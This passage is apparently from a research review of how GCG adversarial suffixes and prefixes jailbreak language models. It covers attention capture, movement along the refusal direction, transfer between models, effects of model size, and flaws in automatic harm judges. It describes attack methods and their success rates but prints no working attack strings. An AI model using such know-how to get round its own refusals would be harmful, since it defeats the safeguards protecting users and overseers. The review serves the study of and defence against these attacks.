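|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 24% |

Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most about two points. Conversely, rewarding capture during the GCG search raised average universality from 11% to 21% on Gemma and from 2% to 9% on Llama, but only from 35% to 39% on Qwen.

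### Where this agrees with the theory

The loss of attention on the request fits the attention suppression theorem. A separate group, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), also found it in *Attention Slipping*. They attacked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and compared the attention on the request with and without a suffix. In Gemma 2 9B, the median ratio of attention with the suffix to attention without it fell from about 0.8 at the start of the GCG search to 0.3 at the end. The suffix had 60 tokens throughout, so its length cannot explain the drop.

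An adversarial suffix can also capture attention easily when the prompt is short. Under softmax, 20 suffix tokens take 90% of the attention from 20 other tokens if their scores are only 2.2 higher. Hahn's dilution result concerns very long strings, so it does little to limit such attacks.

The theory in *Logicbreaks* describes attention moving away from a rule in the prompt. A chatbot's tendency to refuse is in its weights, and these suffixes draw attention away from the request instead. That could keep the model from detecting a reason to refuse, but the model must still use the request to answer it. Perhaps the suffix's capture of attention matters mainly at the template tokens, while later tokens can still attend to the request directly. This capture is also much less selective than rule suppression in *Logicbreaks*, which removes one rule and leaves the other conclusions intact.

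Hu and colleagues propose a defence that sharpens attention by lowering the softmax temperature. It reduced the success of several attacks, but this is weak evidence that it works by restoring attention to the request, because sharpening adds weight to whichever token already has the most. If a request token has a weight of 0.3 and a suffix token has 0.7, halving the temperature changes the weights to 0.16 and 0.84. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the defence may sometimes work because the model misses the harmful request.

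### Adversarial tokens before the request

If an attack had to draw attention away from the request, successful attacks should show this wherever the adversarial tokens stand. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, used GCG to optimise tokens placed either before or after 100 harmful requests. They then tested each set of tokens in its original position and in the other one:

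| Model | Optimised as prefix: original position | Optimised as prefix: either position | Optimised as suffix: original position | Optimised as suffix: either position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 61% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35% | 36% | 40% | 41% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 99% | 91% | 97% |

Neither position is always better, so testing only suffixes can understate a model's vulnerability. In the "either position" columns, the attacker gets two attempts, which accounts for some of the increase.

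In successful prefix attacks, attention in most layers stayed mainly on the request, so a jailbreak doesn't require the loss of attention to the request seen in suffix attacks. Causal masking may explain the difference. Request tokens that come after a prefix can attend to it, so the prefix may already have changed their vectors by the time the template tokens attend to them. The one-layer reasoner in *Logicbreaks* has no such indirect route, because information moves between its positions only once per pass.

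### Moving away from refusal

The grammar experiments led to the prediction that the stronger an attack is, the more the activations for its input should resemble those for a safe input. Jain and colleagues measured only successful attacks, so they could not determine whether this resemblance causes success or results from it.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) also included failures in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. For each of four models, they generated 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 harmful prompts and tested every suffix on the other 99 prompts. They also computed each model's refusal direction, the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. A suffix's *push* is how far it moves a prompt's activation backwards along this direction.

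Push was the most consistent predictor of success. The table shows how much a one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success when push was the only predictor. The last column comes from a regression that also included the prompt's original position along the refusal direction, the suffix's sideways movement and the interactions among all three predictors.

| Model | Odds multiplied by | Variation explained by the fuller regression |
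|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13 | 69% |
| Vicuna-13B | 18 | 50% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35 | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.6 | 19% |

A 13-fold increase in the odds would raise a 5% chance of success to 41%. In the fuller regression, prompts that started further along the refusal direction were harder to jailbreak in three of the models, and for Vicuna this mattered more than push. Sideways movement had a smaller effect, positive in two models and negative in the other two. Similarity in meaning between the new prompt and the one used to optimise the suffix explained at most 5% of the variation.

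These results support Jain and colleagues, but they are correlations from one layer. When Ball and colleagues changed the GCG loss to reward push, attack success on Llama-3.2 rose only from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings and fell at the two strongest.

Moving away from refusal also isn't the same as looking harmless. *HARC* measured harmfulness and refusal separately for three kinds of jailbreak in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, before the model began its reply:

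| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to adopt a persona | Present | Suppressed |
| Rewriting the request with another model | Suppressed | Present |
| Hiding the request in computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

Only the code attack resembled a harmless prompt on both measures. In the other two attacks, both signals became strong once the model was writing its harmful answer, apparently too late to stop it. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that some jailbreaks reduce the refusal signal but leave the model's representation of harm largely intact.

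*HARC* did not test GCG, but *From Stories to Features* (2026) examined a faster variant of it. The study compared activations at the last token before the reply, with and without the adversarial suffix. Across models, the suffixes shifted activations towards features associated with generating harmful content and disclosing secrets. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards a feature for fulfilling requests in cipher. These results make it hard to describe inputs with such suffixes as simply looking safe.

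### What optimised prompts contain

*Logicbreaks* predicts that a suffix will contain words related to its target, and the successful suffixes on GPT-2 often did. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) looked at the contents of optimised prompts more generally. They used GCG on 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters, and on a small model they trained on children's stories, to find strange-looking prompts that make a model respond much as it does to an ordinary sentence.

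To find out which tokens mattered, they removed one at a time and measured how much the model's output changed. One token usually mattered far more than the rest. Punctuation was the most common type of top-ranked token, and nouns were the most common type overall. Ordinary prompts showed the same patterns, so neither pattern is specific to optimisation. In the paper's printed examples, the most influential token is the closing punctuation. This is consistent with how Stambler and colleagues fix the final token when they prove that a string overwhelms a model.

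Optimised prompts used more tokens that were rare in the training data than ordinary prompts did. Melamed and colleagues suggest that models may have learned such tokens poorly, which could make those tokens useful to an optimiser. Some words related to the original prompts also appeared, such as "URL" and "books" in the substitute for a request to invent a web address for a book site. Word association could explain these words as easily as the theory in *Logicbreaks* could. The optimised prompts were also meant to reproduce normal behaviour, so they were not attacks.

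Word order can matter a great deal in a real attack. *FlipJev* (2026) attacked models that return a fixed type of answer, such as yes or no, instead of free text. Its universal suffixes changed the answer on 114 of 264 new documents, or 43%, while a neutral note changed none. Removing or rearranging parts of the suffixes lowered the rate to 4% or less. The hand-built reasoner in *Logicbreaks* would not show this sensitivity to order, because its result does not depend on the order of the rows before the last.

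### Transfer between models

In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that suffixes optimised on small open models also worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other chatbots. Many researchers took this to mean that such suffixes transfer widely. Meade, Patel and Reddy repeated the attack on 13 open models and found that transfer was poor and inconsistent (*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, 2025).

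Developers had trained six of the 13 models for safety with preference optimisation methods such as DPO. Transferred suffixes barely raised the ASR of these six. Meade and colleagues also reproduced the earlier results on several of the original models, so the 2023 measurements were sound but did not generalise.

Even direct attacks often failed on the preference-optimised models. Suffixes optimised on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its ASR by an average of only four points. After 100 GCG steps, attacks had made no progress on Llama-2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B, but had raised the ASR by at least 40 points on several models that had undergone only supervised fine-tuning.

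Jain and colleagues also found preference training more robust in their grammar model, though it barely helped against two of their attacks. The method itself may not be the cause, since Meade and colleagues trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data with each method and found both versions about equally vulnerable. The Llama and Gemma developers may have achieved more through better safety data, larger models or extensive human testing.

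Transfer also depends on direction. Eddoubi and colleagues found that suffixes developed against Llama-2 broke Vicuna on 73% of requests, counting a success in either position, while suffixes developed against Vicuna never broke Llama-2. Success on a second model may therefore reflect that model's weakness more than any mechanism the two share. Attacks on one in-context learner can also fail on another that differs only in its random initialization, so poor transfer doesn't require different training data.

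### Model size

In the tests by Tan and colleagues, larger models resisted GCG better on safety prompts. On requests for harmful computer code, GCG's success rate was about the same at 0.5 billion parameters (66.1%) and 1 billion (63.4%), but fell to 12.3% at 20 billion. That was still three times its success rate against the largest model on the other prompts. Tan and colleagues suggest that harmful intent is harder for a model to recognise in a coding task.

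Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, separated the effect of model size from differences between model families. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same text, as classifiers. On film reviews, the GCG attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% on the smallest model to under 20% on the largest. On spam detection, increasing the size more than 50-fold over part of the range made the model more vulnerable.

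Another task, deciding whether the first of two words is longer than the second, is especially close to the formal-language tasks. The suffix cannot change either word, so a program can compute the right answer. Larger models were no more robust on this task.

Howe, Zajac and colleagues found in an earlier version of the study, *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, that changing the random seed or the pretraining checkpoint could affect robustness as much as a tenfold change in model size. A comparison of three unrelated models therefore cannot establish a trend. Size helped more reliably with adversarial training, because larger models became robust after fewer examples, though they used more total compute.

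### Why the comparison is imperfect

Formal languages usually have between two and a few dozen symbols, all of which a model sees constantly in training. A large language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, including many rare ones. If attacks exploit poorly learned tokens, a model trained on bracket strings cannot reproduce that weakness.

Several of the clearest synthetic results also depend on input vectors that need not correspond to real tokens. The suffixes in *Logicbreaks* must contain negative numbers, and Jain and colleagues optimised vectors that match no token. GCG shows that real tokens can cause failures in large models, but it does not show that these failures arise in the same way. None of the large-model studies above identifies a token that acts as a negative fact.

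An attack on a parity recogniser can target the error itself, because each string has a single correct parity and the other verdict is wrong. A chatbot, however, can refuse in many ways or comply only in part, and GCG's usual target, an agreeable opening, is only a proxy for compliance. Ben-Tov and colleagues recorded replies that began by agreeing and then refused. Such replies would be close to GCG's target even though the attack had failed.

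Finally, a rule in the prompt occupies particular tokens, whereas a refusal learned in training does not. An attacker can draw attention away from the rule's tokens, and a defender can boost attention to them, as Guardieiro and colleagues did.

### Judges in place of an oracle

The lack of an exact oracle makes the evidence from large models less reliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four automatic judges on responses from four models under five kinds of attack. One judge's scores for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. The AUROC is the chance that a judge ranks a random harmful response above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Combining judges did not solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

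Judge errors matter most when an attack makes many attempts. The Best-of-N attack alters the request at random up to 10,000 times. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies, 10,000 independent attempts will almost certainly produce at least one false success. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported attack success rate (ASR) but the lowest after correction for judge errors. The correction multiplies the reported ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also consider harmful, so a reported ASR of 80% with a precision of 25% becomes 20%.

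The study selected its responses with another judge, a fine-tuned model called StrongREJECT. People rated 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful and 5,205 harmless, which gives a precision of about 22%. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round: it attaches 78% to the smaller number.)

Ben-Tov and colleagues also used StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge, so their universality scores may be too high. But they set a stricter threshold and did not use Best-of-N, so the 22% does not carry over directly to their results. Their blocking experiments are probably less affected, since a judge that wrongly flags some replies is unlikely to produce such a large and consistent change.

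Ball and colleagues, by contrast, found that their judge agreed with people 98.65% of the time. Both findings can be right, because high agreement is easy to achieve when most replies are plain refusals. If only 1.4% of attacks succeed, a judge that labels every reply a refusal is right 98.6% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left most plain refusals out of its sample.

Large models can also be tested without a judge. The word-length task has exact answers, and *FlipJev* counted changed decisions directly. Such tests are closer to a membership oracle, but they measure classification errors rather than refusal of harmful requests.

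### Whether small models help or mislead

Small models can be a poor guide to attacks on large ones because they can leave out the feature that matters. In a one-layer reasoner, for example, a prefix cannot act indirectly through the request. A grammar model that learns about safety only by learning to refuse cannot separate harmfulness from refusal. Adding heads and layers can also remove a weakness; Varre and colleagues found that it made single-token flips harder. Attacks on large models are less uniform than the small models alone would suggest.

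Agreement between the synthetic results and attacks on large language models can also mislead. Any suffix that strongly influences a model is likely to draw attention away from other parts of the input, so observing this effect gives only modest support for a particular theorem. Dependence on word order is a sharper test, and the simple reasoner's prediction about it is wrong.

The argument for studying small models is that it yields predictions precise enough to fail tests on large language models. *Logicbreaks* specified which tokens should lose attention, so later studies could check that prediction, intervene on attention and find prefix attacks that don't fit. Jain and colleagues' account raised the equally clear question of whether successful attacks move activations further than failed ones, and Ball and colleagues found that they do.

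Small models can also make a pattern easier to see before researchers look for it in larger ones. Melamed and colleagues gave their children's-story model a vocabulary of whole words, because the word fragments in ordinary vocabularies make optimised prompts hard to read. The optimised prompts tended to contain rare tokens, both for this model and for Pythia-1.4B, the only larger model whose training data they could check.
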